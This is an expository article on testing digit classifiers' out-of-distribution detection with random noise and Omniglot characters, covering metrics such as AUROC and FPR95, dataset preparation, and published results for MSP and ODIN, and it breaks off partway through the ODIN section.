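# Noise and Omniglot as out-of-distribution tests for digit classifiers

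## What an out-of-distribution test measures

An out-of-distribution test measures how well a classifier, or a rule attached to it, separates inputs that resemble its training data from inputs that do not. For image classifiers, the usual small-scale setting is MNIST, a public database of digits handwritten by US Census Bureau employees and American high-school students. It holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a 28-by-28 grid of grey values. Training adjusts a classifier's parameters until it assigns most of the training images to the right digit, and the test images are then used to measure its error rate on new digits. Such errors are rare; in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a plain three-layer network misclassified 1.69% of the test images.

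That error rate covers only digits. The classifier has ten outputs, one per digit, and its answer is the digit with the largest output. It has no output for "not a digit", so it classifies even a picture of a shoe as a digit, such as 3 or 8. This design assumes that no classes exist beyond those in the training data, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) calls the closed set assumption.

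Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, gave three reasons to doubt that adding an eleventh output, for "None", would solve the problem. Somebody must first decide whether the "None" class contains every other array of pixels or only natural images. A finite training sample must then capture the diversity of that class, and the model must be much larger to represent it. They allowed that the idea might work tolerably on low-dimensional problems, and MNIST is about as low-dimensional as image data gets, but they expected the difficulties to worsen with larger images.

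The missing output is dangerous because a wrong answer looks exactly like a right one. If a form-reading system finds a letter in a box meant for a number, it passes a digit to the next stage, and nobody downstream has any reason to check it. Hendrycks and Gimpel raised the same concern about medicine, where a diagnostic model might confidently classify cases that it should flag for a doctor. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a remedy, which is to reject such inputs or hand them to a person. Both options require a way to detect those inputs.

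Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID). For an MNIST classifier, these are the MNIST test digits. Inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). Most tests of digit classifiers use OOD inputs that show no digit, commonly random noise or handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection.

### From logits to a detector

The classifier's raw outputs, one per class, are its logits. They can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

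pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of class i and the sum runs over all classes. Take a small classifier with only three classes, the digits 1, 4 and 7, and an image for which it produces the logits 1, 0 and 2.

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Sum | | 11.11 | 1.00 |

The classifier's answer is 7. The probability of that top class, 0.67, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

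The exponential makes this number sensitive to changes in the logits. Raising the logit of the 7 from 2 to 4 increases its probability from 0.67 to 0.94. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed much of neural networks' unjustified confidence to this fast growth. When they fed random Gaussian noise to their MNIST classifier, the average maximum softmax probability (MSP) was 91%.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 10 from each of the three, which makes them −9, −10 and −8, leaves the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the differences between logits. An image with low logits for every digit can therefore have the same MSP as an image with high ones. The formula compares the digits only with one another and has no term for "no digit".

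Another cause is that training rewards only features that tell the trained classes apart, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane a cat or a dog if the airplane happens to have a feature that separates the two, however little it looks like either. Similarly, a classifier that tells a 7 from a 1 by the horizontal bar at the top could label a capital T a 7. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it photographs of dogs. The network's internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a detector that measured distance in those features did barely better than guessing.

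MSP can still be useful for detection when its confidence is poorly calibrated, because OOD images only need to tend to score lower than ID images, even if both score high. Hendrycks and Gimpel found this tendency in image, text and speech tasks, and MSP has been the baseline ever since.

A detector gives each input a single score, which is higher for inputs that look more like the training data, and compares it with a threshold. It accepts inputs that score at or above the threshold and rejects the rest as OOD. MSP is one possible score; others use the logits directly or the network's internal features. With any score, raising the threshold can reject more OOD inputs but also more genuine digits. For example, an MSP threshold of 0.95 rejects a noise image that scores 0.91, but also a sloppily written 4 that scores 0.90.

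### AUROC and FPR95

Since each threshold gives a different balance of errors, researchers mostly report a figure that does not depend on the threshold. With ID as the positive class, each threshold has a true positive rate, the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts, and a false positive rate, the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. A value of 50% is chance, and 100% means that every ID input scores higher than every OOD input.

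With a few images one can compute it by hand. Let four MNIST digits score 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, and let three OOD images score 0.97, 0.85 and 0.60. There are 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of one digit and one OOD image. The digits at 0.99 and 0.98 each outscore all three OOD images, which makes six correct pairs. The digits at 0.95 and 0.90 each lose to the OOD image at 0.97 and beat the other two, which makes four more. Ten correct pairs out of 12 give an AUROC of 83%. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

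FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts at a single threshold, the one at which it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. On the full MNIST test set, the threshold is the score that 500 of the 10,000 digits fall below, and OOD images that score at or above it are false positives. Four digits are too few to accept exactly 95%, so the nearest equivalent is to accept all four. This puts the threshold at 0.90, where the detector accepts the OOD image at 0.97 and rejects the other two, for a false positive rate of 33%. FPR99 is the same measure with 99% of ID inputs accepted.

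A detector can have a seemingly adequate AUROC and a very poor FPR95. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested the MSP baseline on a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, with Gaussian noise as the OOD set. AUROC was 84.3%, but FPR95 was 99.2%, so a threshold that kept 95% of the photographs also let through nearly all the noise. This could happen if, for example, every noise image had the same score, above 16% of the photographs and below the other 84%. AUROC would then be 84%, but FPR95 would be 100%, because its threshold sits above only the lowest-scoring 5% of photographs and all the noise would clear it.

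A network can have a high AUROC and still make bad mistakes on individual images. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST and tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, using the spread of the predicted probabilities as the score. The AUROC was 0.97, but the network's uncertainty was very low for some of the clothing images.

Published values of FPR at 95% are also comparable only when the researchers treated the same class as positive. Liang and colleagues used ID. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, uses OOD, so its FPR at 95% is the share of ID images that a detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD images. In the seven-image example, catching all three OOD images means rejecting every image that scores 0.97 or less, including two of the four digits. The rate is therefore 50%, compared with 33% when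 ID is the positive class, for the same detector and the same scores. AUROC does not change when the classes swap roles. Neither measure accounts for how common OOD inputs are in use, which matters when choosing a threshold.

### One score for one pair of datasets

If we keep the four digits but replace the three OOD images with others that score 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, AUROC becomes 100%, even though the classifier, the detector and the ID scores are unchanged. A perfect AUROC therefore describes how well a detector separates one ID dataset from one OOD dataset, and a different OOD dataset may well give a different figure.

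In practice, results differ enough between dataset pairs to change how the methods rank. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared well-known detectors, including MSP, on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets and found that none was inherently better than the others. Each detector's reputation was based on results from a particular selection of pairs.

The problem is worse for detectors fitted to OOD examples. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted a linear rule to the internal features of classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. When they fitted the rule using half the images of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half, the average AUROC was 94.5%. When they fitted it to other OOD datasets and tested it on an unseen one, the average fell to 74.7%. A score that used no OOD data reached 80.8%, so fitting made detection worse on unseen datasets.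 The rule had picked up characteristics of particular datasets, and held-out images from the same dataset could not reveal this because they share those characteristics. Plain MSP avoids this problem because it is not fitted to OOD data, but its AUROC still applies only to the pair of datasets used in the test.

### Semantic and covariate shift, near and far

The choice of OOD dataset depends on how it should differ from the digits. Semantic shift is a change in what the image shows, so that no trained class is correct, as when an MNIST classifier is given a handwritten K. Covariate shift is a change in appearance that does not alter the correct class. For example, a photograph of a 7 on a house front differs from an MNIST 7 in its colour, shadow and printed shape, but the correct class is still 7.

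Most work on OOD detection aims to detect only semantic shift. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a digit benchmark on this principle. They trained on MNIST and counted two other digit datasets, one of house numbers and one of handwritten postal digits, as in-distribution (ID) because a good classifier should generalise to them. Zhang and colleagues likewise count a blurry image of a dog as a dog. When Yang, Zhou and Liu tested a respected detector that computes its score from all the logits, the scores failed to separate the groups, and it classified everything as ID, including photographs and textures.

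Not everyone uses the term this way. Valdenegro-Toro counts cats and dogs as OOD if they look very different from those in the training set, which would make the house-front 7 OOD as well. Rejecting the 7 is therefore an error under the first convention but correct under the second. An evaluator who puts photographed digits in the OOD set without choosing a convention rewards a detector for rejecting legible digits.

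The distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD builds on these two shifts. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data but belong to other classes, as when a classifier trained on the digits 0 to 8 is given a 9 with the same pen strokes, scanning and size. Far-OOD inputs differ in both content and basic appearance, and noise is the clearest example for a digit classifier. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) and *COOkeD* (2025) both separate the two by covariate shift, which is absent in near-OOD data and obvious in far-OOD data, though researchers disagree about which category particular datasets belong to.

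Far-OOD data is usually easier to detect, probably because it differs from the training digits in both class and appearance, and a detector that responds to either difference will do well. A detector that responds only to appearance could score 100% on noise but have no basis for detecting a 9 if that digit was left out of training.

### Why every OOD test set is a proxy

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set is a proxy for the inputs that a detector will receive in future use, in proportions that nobody knows beforehand. Users would like to know how often the detector fails on everything that is not a digit, but nobody can measure that because nobody can sample from "everything else". The MNIST format has 784 pixels and 256 grey levels, which allows about 10^1888 images. Drawing from them evenly, by giving each pixel a random grey level, produces noise and practically never a letter or a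 shoe. An office scanner produces letters, smudges and crossed-out entries, and hardly ever noise. The test result applies to future use to the extent that the future inputs resemble the test set, and the test cannot establish that resemblance.

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved several theorems on when OOD detection is impossible to learn, but noted that some of the conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that detection can be unlearnable even when the ID and OOD distributions never overlap. Any finite sample of training images fits infinitely many pairs of ID and OOD distributions, and no single detection rule does well on all of them. Detection becomes learnable if a fixed minimum distance separates the two distributions,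 although there may be no general bound on how many training examples this takes. The learner has not seen the OOD data, so it has to assume that this gap exists, and a good score on one OOD dataset is evidence of separation from that dataset only.

To account for this gap in knowledge, Shafaei and colleagues set each detector's threshold and other parameters with one OOD dataset and measured its accuracy on another. They repeated this over 308 combinations of three datasets. The usual two-dataset test, which uses the same OOD source for fitting and scoring, gave more optimistic results. On larger and more realistic images, accuracy under the three-dataset test fell towards chance.

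## Choosing and preparing noise and Omniglot images

Researchers test digit classifiers on random noise and Omniglot characters largely because of work by Hendrycks and Gimpel. They trained a fully connected three-layer network, with 256 units per layer, on MNIST for 30 passes through the data. They then measured how well MSP separated the full set of test digits from five OOD sets. Three sets contained real images in greyscale: Omniglot characters, typeface letters from notMNIST, and photographs from CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. The other two were Gaussian noise and uniform noise. They offered these pairings as standard tasks and hoped that other researchers would improve on their baseline.

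Later papers reused these test sets. Liang and colleagues used all five, along with the same network design, to compare their detector with the baseline. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) used all but the photographs. *The Effect of Optimization Methods on the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Approaches* (Abdelzad, Czarnecki and Salay, 2020) kept Omniglot and both kinds of noise. Researchers need to compare a new detector's scores with published ones, so a test set can stay in use for years after anyone last asked whether it is a good one.

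Both kinds of input have advantages besides comparability. Noise can be generated in any quantity and needs no labels. For practical purposes it also contains no digits, so every noise image that a detector accepts is an error. Omniglot is closer to what a form reader might receive. Each image contains one isolated handwritten character, as in MNIST, but nearly all the characters are ones the classifier was not trained on. Omniglot has 1,623 characters, compared with ten letters in notMNIST, so a score on it depends less on the quirks of a few shapes.

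Researchers still use noise and Omniglot, but rarely together. *Resultant* (2024) lists Omniglot among its greyscale OOD sets. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested MNIST classifiers on Omniglot, notMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of cursive Japanese characters, but not on noise. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) tests its MNIST models only on Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, and Valdenegro-Toro's table of common OOD sets for MNIST includes neither noise nor Omniglot. Noise still appears in work on colour photographs. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) includes Gaussian noise, and *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses it as the example of extreme shift for a CIFAR-10 classifier. These six works are a small sample, but they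 suggest that comparing an MNIST detector with new papers will require Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, and that noise and Omniglot are mainly useful for comparison with older papers.

### Making the noise

Hendrycks and Gimpel described their synthetic images only as random normal and random uniform noise. Liang and colleagues gave the numbers. Adapted to MNIST, their recipe runs as follows:

1. Put pixel values on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).
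2. Draw a value for each of the 784 pixels, independently of all the others. For uniform noise, draw it evenly from the range 0 to 1. For Gaussian noise, draw it from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.
3. Clip the Gaussian images: replace every value below 0 with 0 and every value above 1 with 1.
4. Repeat until there are 10,000 images of each kind, as many as there are MNIST test digits.
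5. If the classifier normalises its inputs, pass the noise through the same normalisation as the digits.

The fifth step is an addition, since Liang and colleagues do not state whether normalisation followed.

Clipping has a large effect on the Gaussian images. A standard deviation of 1 is as wide as the whole range from black to white, so black and white each lie only half a standard deviation from the mean. The share of values below 0 is

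P(x < 0) = Φ((0 − 0.5) / 1) = Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.309

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. By symmetry, the share above 1 is also 0.309. After clipping, 31% of the pixels are therefore pure black, 31% are pure white, and the other 38% are shades of grey. In a single 28-by-28 image, that makes about 242 black pixels, 242 white ones and 300 grey ones. A uniform noise image stored in 256 grey levels has only about three pure black pixels and three pure white ones. Both kinds of noise have an average brightness of 0.5, but clipped Gaussian noise looks like the static on an untuned television, and uniform noise has much less contrast.

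"Gaussian noise" can refer to two quite different tests, depending on whether the pixel values are clipped. Vernekar and colleagues give the same mean and variance but do not mention clipping, while Abdelzad and colleagues, who include several of the same people, clip to the range 0 to 1. If Vernekar and colleagues did not clip, 62% of their pixels lay outside the range that an image file can hold. They may have intended this, because they also built an OOD set from points on a large sphere around the origin to test inputs outside the pixel range.

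Normalisation can matter as much as clipping. Many MNIST classifiers subtract the average pixel value of the training set, about 0.13, and divide by the standard deviation, about 0.31. Noise generated before this step corresponds to an image that can be saved and viewed. If an evaluator instead feeds uniform values between 0 and 1 into the network after normalisation, a value v corresponds to a pixel of 0.13 + 0.31v, so the network in effect receives an image whose greys run only from 0.13 to 0.44. Standard normal noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, fed in at the same point has the same average brightness and spread as the digits. This removes two easy cues, but a third of the noise has pixel values below 0, which is darker than black.

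The table converts each version back to the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

| Noise | Average | Standard deviation | At or below black | At or above white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, made before normalisation | 0.50 | 0.29 | under 1% | under 1% |
| Gaussian (0.5, 1), clipped, made before | 0.50 | 0.43 | 31% | 31% |
| Gaussian (0.5, 1), unclipped, made before | 0.50 | 1.00 | 31% | 31% |
| Uniform, made after normalisation | 0.28 | 0.09 | none | none |
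| Standard normal, made after normalisation | 0.13 | 0.31 | 34% | under 1% |

The parameters also can't be interpreted without the pixel scale. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* clips its noise at 0 and 255, the usual limits for stored images. A mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 on a 0-to-1 scale correspond to 127.5 and 255 on this scale. Without that conversion, the image would look entirely black.

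Finally, generating more noise images adds little variety. Because the pixels are independent, their average hardly changes from one image to the next. For uniform noise, the standard deviation of that average is 0.29 / √784, or about 0.01, so nearly all images have an average brightness between 0.47 and 0.53. A million noise images would therefore test much the same narrow kind of input as ten thousand.

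### What Omniglot contains

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) used Omniglot in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* to study how people and machines learn a new character from a single example. They took printed alphabets from omniglot.com, an online encyclopedia of writing systems, and recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to copy them. Participants drew on a web page with a mouse, trackpad or tablet and were told to be as accurate as possible.

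According to the dataset's repository, *Omniglot data set for one-shot learning*, Omniglot has 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. Twenty people drew each character, which makes 32,460 images. Each image is 105 by 105 pixels, in black and white with no greys. According to *Measuring the Data Efficiency of Deep Learning Methods* (2019), an alphabet has between 14 and 55 characters, so a random sample of images contains more from some scripts than from others. *Contrastive-to-Self-Supervised* (2026) counts 15 of the 50 scripts as fictional or modern, including one from the television series *Futurama*.

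The standard split has a background set of 30 alphabets, for learning about characters in general, and an evaluation set of 20. Lake and colleagues assigned the alphabets at random, except that they put the six most common ones (Latin, Greek, Japanese, Korean, Hebrew and Tagalog) in the background set. The background set has 964 characters (19,280 images), and the evaluation set has 659 (13,180 images). TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, distributes the two sets as "train" and "test". An MNIST classifier trains on neither, so both are available for an OOD test. An evaluator who also wants to tune a detector on Omniglot can tune on one set and test on the other, so that the two at least share no alphabets.

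Researchers use quite different sets of images under the name Omniglot. *Resultant* uses all 32,460. *Variational bagging* (2025), which is about image generation rather than OOD detection, uses a 28-by-28 version with 24,345 training and 8,070 test images. The total of 32,415 is 45 short of the full collection, and neither part matches the standard split. Raina and Schmah wanted 5,000 images, so they picked 250 characters at random, each with 20 drawings.

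Hendrycks and Gimpel do not say how many Omniglot images they used, but their results allow an estimate. For one of their measures, chance level equals the share of ID images in the test, and they list it as 52% for Omniglot. With 10,000 digits, that implies about 9,200 Omniglot images. Either half of the standard split contains far more, so they probably selected certain alphabets or characters, but they do not say which. Someone who repeats the test on the evaluation set is therefore using different images. In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) made a similar complaint about research on learning from single examples, where new splits and procedures had made the task easier and results hard to compare.

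### Converting the drawings to MNIST format

An MNIST classifier accepts only 28-by-28 images, so researchers have to shrink the Omniglot drawings. Papers tend to describe this step briefly. Hendrycks and Gimpel state that they resized images when necessary, while Vernekar and colleagues and Abdelzad and colleagues each state that they downsampled Omniglot to 28 by 28. These descriptions do not specify the polarity of the ink, the method of shrinking, the thickness of the strokes or the position of the character, all of which affect how closely an Omniglot character resembles an MNIST digit.

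MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background (*No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions*, 2026), while Omniglot characters are dark ink on white. Subtracting every pixel value from 1 inverts the Omniglot images to match MNIST. Without this step, the Omniglot images are mostly white and the digit images mostly black, so average brightness alone is enough to tell them apart.

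A fully connected network can also behave oddly on such images. Dozens of pixels near the edges are black in every MNIST training image. If black has the value 0, the weights attached to those pixels keep their random initial values throughout training, unless weight decay shrinks them. A white border therefore adds arbitrary amounts to the network's hidden units, and the classifier's confidence depends partly on chance. A detector that rejects these images may be responding only to the reversed colours, so the rejection is weak evidence that it can detect unfamiliar characters.

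**Shrinking.** Going from 105 pixels to 28 divides every length by 3.75. A line 3 pixels wide, which is roughly what Omniglot has, becomes 0.8 pixels wide. MNIST strokes are usually two or three pixels wide. What happens to a line thinner than a pixel depends on the method:

- Averaging over the area that each new pixel covers turns the line grey and faint.
- Nearest-neighbour sampling copies one original pixel for each new pixel and ignores the rest. It keeps the line at full strength but sometimes misses it. The method reads only 28 of the 105 columns, and a vertical line 3 pixels wide falls between two of them in about one position out of five. A slanted line can break into pieces for the same reason.

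Faint or broken strokes are uncommon in MNIST. They make Omniglot easier to reject for reasons unrelated to which character the image shows.

An evaluator can avoid faint strokes by thickening the lines before shrinking the image. A cleaner way is to skip the image files and redraw each character at 28 by 28 from its pen path, with a line of any width. The Omniglot repository includes the pen path for every drawing as timed coordinates.

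**Size and position.** Each MNIST digit is scaled to fit a 20-by-20 box and centred by mass in a 28-by-28 image. Omniglot characters vary in size and position because participants were free to choose both. Shrinking the whole frame to 28 by 28 reduces a character 60 pixels tall to 16 pixels, compared with 20 for a typical digit. Cropping the image to the ink, scaling the longer side to 20 pixels and centring the result by mass matches MNIST's procedure. This shrinks the same character by a factor of 3 instead of 3.75, so its original lines would need to be 7 or 8 pixels wide to match MNIST's thickness. Position matters most for a fully connected network, which has separate weights for every pixel. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, should tolerate an off-centre character better.

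Each of these corrections removes a difference in appearance but not the difference in class, so the test should become harder as it moves from far-OOD towards near-OOD. How much harder will depend on the detector. Some difference in appearance will remain. Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022), who made a replacement for Omniglot with their printed-character generator *OmniPrint*, remarked that Omniglot's characters do not look natural. Drawing them with a mouse left wobbles and corners that a pen would not. Vernekar and colleagues found a closer match in EMNIST's handwritten English letters, which they called a challenging set because it resembles MNIST so much.

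An evaluator with time for two versions could just shrink the Omniglot images and reverse their colours for a rough comparison with older papers, and use characters fully matched to the digits for a stricter test. If the scores differ widely, the detector was relying on line width or position.

### Characters that look like digits

Some Omniglot characters are indistinguishable from digits. A plain circle looks like a 0, and a single vertical stroke looks like a 1. The Latin o, the Greek omicron and the Korean letter ieung are all circles or near-circles, and all three scripts are in the background set. If a classifier labels one of these characters 0 with high confidence, no one could detect a mistake from the pixels. These characters clearly overlap with the ID classes, and Valdenegro-Toro notes that evaluators sometimes have to remove such images from the OOD set.

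Some Omniglot characters look like digits, which limits how well a detector can score using shape alone. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of the 1,623 characters do, making up 1.8% of the images. An ideal detector that uses only shape would give every other Omniglot character a lower score than any digit, but it could not distinguish the 30 look-alikes from digits, so its AUROC on those images would be 50%. Its overall AUROC would be 100% − 1.8% / 2, or about 99.1%, and its FPR95 could not fall below about 1.8%.

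The same arithmetic makes a perfect score suspicious. With the full collection, just two look-alike characters, such as the Latin o and the Greek omicron, would lower the ideal detector's AUROC to 99.94%, which rounds to 99.9%. Yet Liang and colleagues report detectors whose AUROC on Omniglot rounds to 100.0%, as do Vernekar and colleagues. Either their test images included almost no look-alikes, or the detectors rejected circles that a person would read as zeros, in which case they must have responded to something like line width or brightness.

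The safest remedy is to look at one drawing of each character, which takes an hour or two, and remove the look-alikes before computing any scores. Using the classifier's confidence to find them would be quicker, but it would remove the genuine OOD images that the classifier gets most wrong, and so inflate the result. Leaving out whole alphabets, such as Latin and Greek, is easy to describe but misses look-alikes in other scripts, such as circles and strokes. Some cases will remain doubtful, since a z can pass for a 2 in one person's handwriting but not in another's.

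Rotating Omniglot characters can make more of them look like digits. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum describe how researchers enlarged the dataset by rotating characters in steps of 90 degrees and treating the results as new classes. A quarter turn makes a horizontal bar look like a 1, so a digit test should use the original drawings.

### What to state so that others can repeat the test

A repeatable test needs the same classifier as well as identical images. Liang and colleagues describe their MNIST classifier as the one that Hendrycks and Gimpel used, but its test accuracy was 99.34%, compared with 98.31% in the original. The baseline's AUROC on Gaussian noise also rose from 90% to 99.7%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's description gives no parameters for the noise, so a reader cannot tell how much of this gap came from the images and how much from the training.

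Differences in training alone can produce large differences in detection results. Abdelzad and colleagues trained the same network on Fashion-MNIST with seven optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights. Accuracy stayed between 95.6% and 97.1%, but the AUROC of a distance-based detector on uniform noise varied widely.

To make a test on noise or Omniglot repeatable, a paper should state:

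- the classifier's architecture, optimiser, number of training runs and accuracy on the MNIST test digits;
- the pixel scale, the normalisation constants, and whether the noise enters before or after normalisation;
- for each kind of noise, the distribution and its parameters, any clipping limits, the number of images and the random seed;
- the source of the Omniglot images (the official files, the pen paths or a copy that someone else had already shrunk);
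- the alphabets, characters and drawings included, and the total number of images;
- whether the colours are reversed;
- the cropping, final character size, resizing method, line thickening and centring, in the order of application;
- the characters removed as look-alikes, by alphabet and number, and the rule for removing them;
- the number of ID digits, and how the evaluator chose them if they are not the full test set;
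- a dozen images from each OOD set exactly as the classifier receives them, printed next to MNIST digits, so that readers can spot a mistake such as unreversed ink at a glance.

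## What detectors do on noise and unfamiliar characters

The best-known MNIST results on noise and Omniglot date from 2016 to 2020. They still help explain how each kind of detector works and where it fails, but they don't indicate the best scores possible today.

### High confidence and good ranking

With MSP as the detector, Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained the following results on their fully connected network.

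| OOD set | Average MSP | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |
| Omniglot | 86% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs in greyscale | 87% | 95% |
| Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| notMNIST letters | 92% | 85% |

The classifier's average confidence on noise images, which contain no digit, is 91%, yet the AUROC for detecting them is 90%. Both figures can be right because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. An MNIST classifier gives most digits an MSP very close to 1, so 0.91 is low by comparison. For example, if nine digits in ten score 0.999, the tenth scores 0.85, and every noise image scores 0.91, then a random digit scores higher than a random noise image 90% of the time. These hypothetical scores match both the AUROC and the average confidence in the experiment.

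The two columns are in exactly opposite order. The digits and their scores are the same in every row, so AUROC can change only when the OOD scores change.

Misclassified digits had an average MSP of 86%, the same as Omniglot characters. A low MSP therefore indicates that the classifier is uncertain, which may be because the character is unfamiliar or because a digit is badly written.

Omniglot was easier for this detector to flag than Gaussian noise, although its characters look far more like digits. The contrast of the noise may explain this. Clipped Gaussian noise has more contrast than uniform noise, which can push the network's hidden units further from their usual values and widen the gaps between logits. This is a guess, since the exact noise recipe is unknown.

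The printed letters of notMNIST were the hardest of the five sets to detect. In two later papers, MSP again scored lower on notMNIST than on Omniglot or either type of noise.

### The same detector on other networks

MSP's scores do not carry over from one MNIST classifier to another, even though MSP has no parameters to tune. Two further studies provide comparisons. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) describes a convolutional network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (Aigrain and Detyniecki, 2019) describes a larger convolutional network trained on slightly rotated, zoomed and shifted digits.

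| MSP results from | Accuracy on digits | Omniglot | notMNIST | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | 98.31% | 96% | 85% | 90% | 99% |
| Liang and colleagues | 99.34% | 99.6% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Vernekar and colleagues | 99.0% | 100.0% | 97.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Abdelzad and colleagues | 99.22% | 97.6% | not tested | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Aigrain and Detyniecki | 99.65% | not tested | not tested | 24.1% | 21.2% |

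The first two rows are the most puzzling, because the networks were supposed to be the same. Generating the noise differently could explain the higher score on Gaussian noise, but not the 12-point increase on notMNIST. Resizing the letters differently might have contributed. A simpler explanation is that the trained networks differed, as their accuracies suggest. Plain fully connected networks trained on unaltered digits usually reach about 98.5% accuracy, so Liang and colleagues may have used an additional training technique, such as adding distorted copies of the digits.

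Random variation between training runs is probably too small to explain the gap. In their study of optimisers, Abdelzad and colleagues trained the same convolutional network five times with Adam, starting from different random weights. The standard deviation of MSP's AUROC was about 0.4 points on Omniglot and 0.7 to 0.8 points on the two noises. Fully connected networks may vary more, but a 10-point gap would still be far outside that range.

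High accuracy does not guarantee that MSP will detect noise either. Aigrain and Detyniecki's network was the most accurate of the five, but its AUROC on noise was far below chance. An AUROC of 24.1% means that a random noise image had a higher MSP than a random digit in about three pairs out of four. FPR95 was 100% on both types of noise. MSP worked well on the same network with CIFAR-10 photographs (AUROC 98.4%) and Fashion-MNIST clothing (93.7%), so an evaluator who tested only real images would have missed the failure.

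The logits of this network still contained useful information. Their average was clearly higher for correctly classified digits than for noise, but softmax discards the overall level. Aigrain and Detyniecki trained a small three-layer network to predict from the ten logits whether a classification was correct, and its AUROC was 100.0% on both noises. However, they had trained it on 700 examples of each kind of noise, so the result shows that the logits of noise and digits differ, but not whether the small network would detect kinds of noise it had not been trained on.

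### ODIN: temperature and input perturbation

ODIN is the detector that Liang and colleagues proposed as an improvement on MSP. It leaves the trained classifier unchanged and computes a new score for each image x in four steps:

1. Divide every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. The largest resulting probability is S(x; T). With T = 1 it is the ordinary MSP.
2. Compute the gradient of log S(x; T) with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the score.
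3. Change every pixel by a small amount ε in that direction: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)).
4. Run the changed image x′ through the classifier and use S(x′; T) as the detector's score.

**Temperature.** Let z₁ to z_N be the logits of the N classes and z_top the largest of them. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_top / T) gives

1 / S = Σⱼ exp(−(z_top − zⱼ) / T)

When T is very large, every exponent is close to zero, and exp(−u) is then approximately 1 − u. The sum becomes

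1 / S ≈ N − (1 / T) Σⱼ (z_top − zⱼ)

N and T are the same for every image, so the order of the scores depends only on the sum of the gaps between the top logit and the others. The average gap, which Liang and colleagues call U₁, gives the same order.

Ordinary MSP weights the gaps between the top logit and the others very unequally. Because of the exponential, a class whose logit is far below the top one barely affects the score, but a single close class can lower it however far behind the rest are. In an example with the classes 1, 4 and 7, a digit that could be either a 7 or a 1 has one such close class, while an OOD image resembles none of the three.

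| Image | Logits for 1, 4 and 7 | MSP | Average gap | Score at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous 7 | 10, −4, 12 | 0.88 | 9 | 0.3353 |
| OOD image | 2, 2, 5 | 0.91 | 3 | 0.3340 |

MSP gives the OOD image a higher score than the digit, and using the high temperature reverses the order. Both scores are then barely above one third, the value for three equal logits, but a threshold between them separates the two images.

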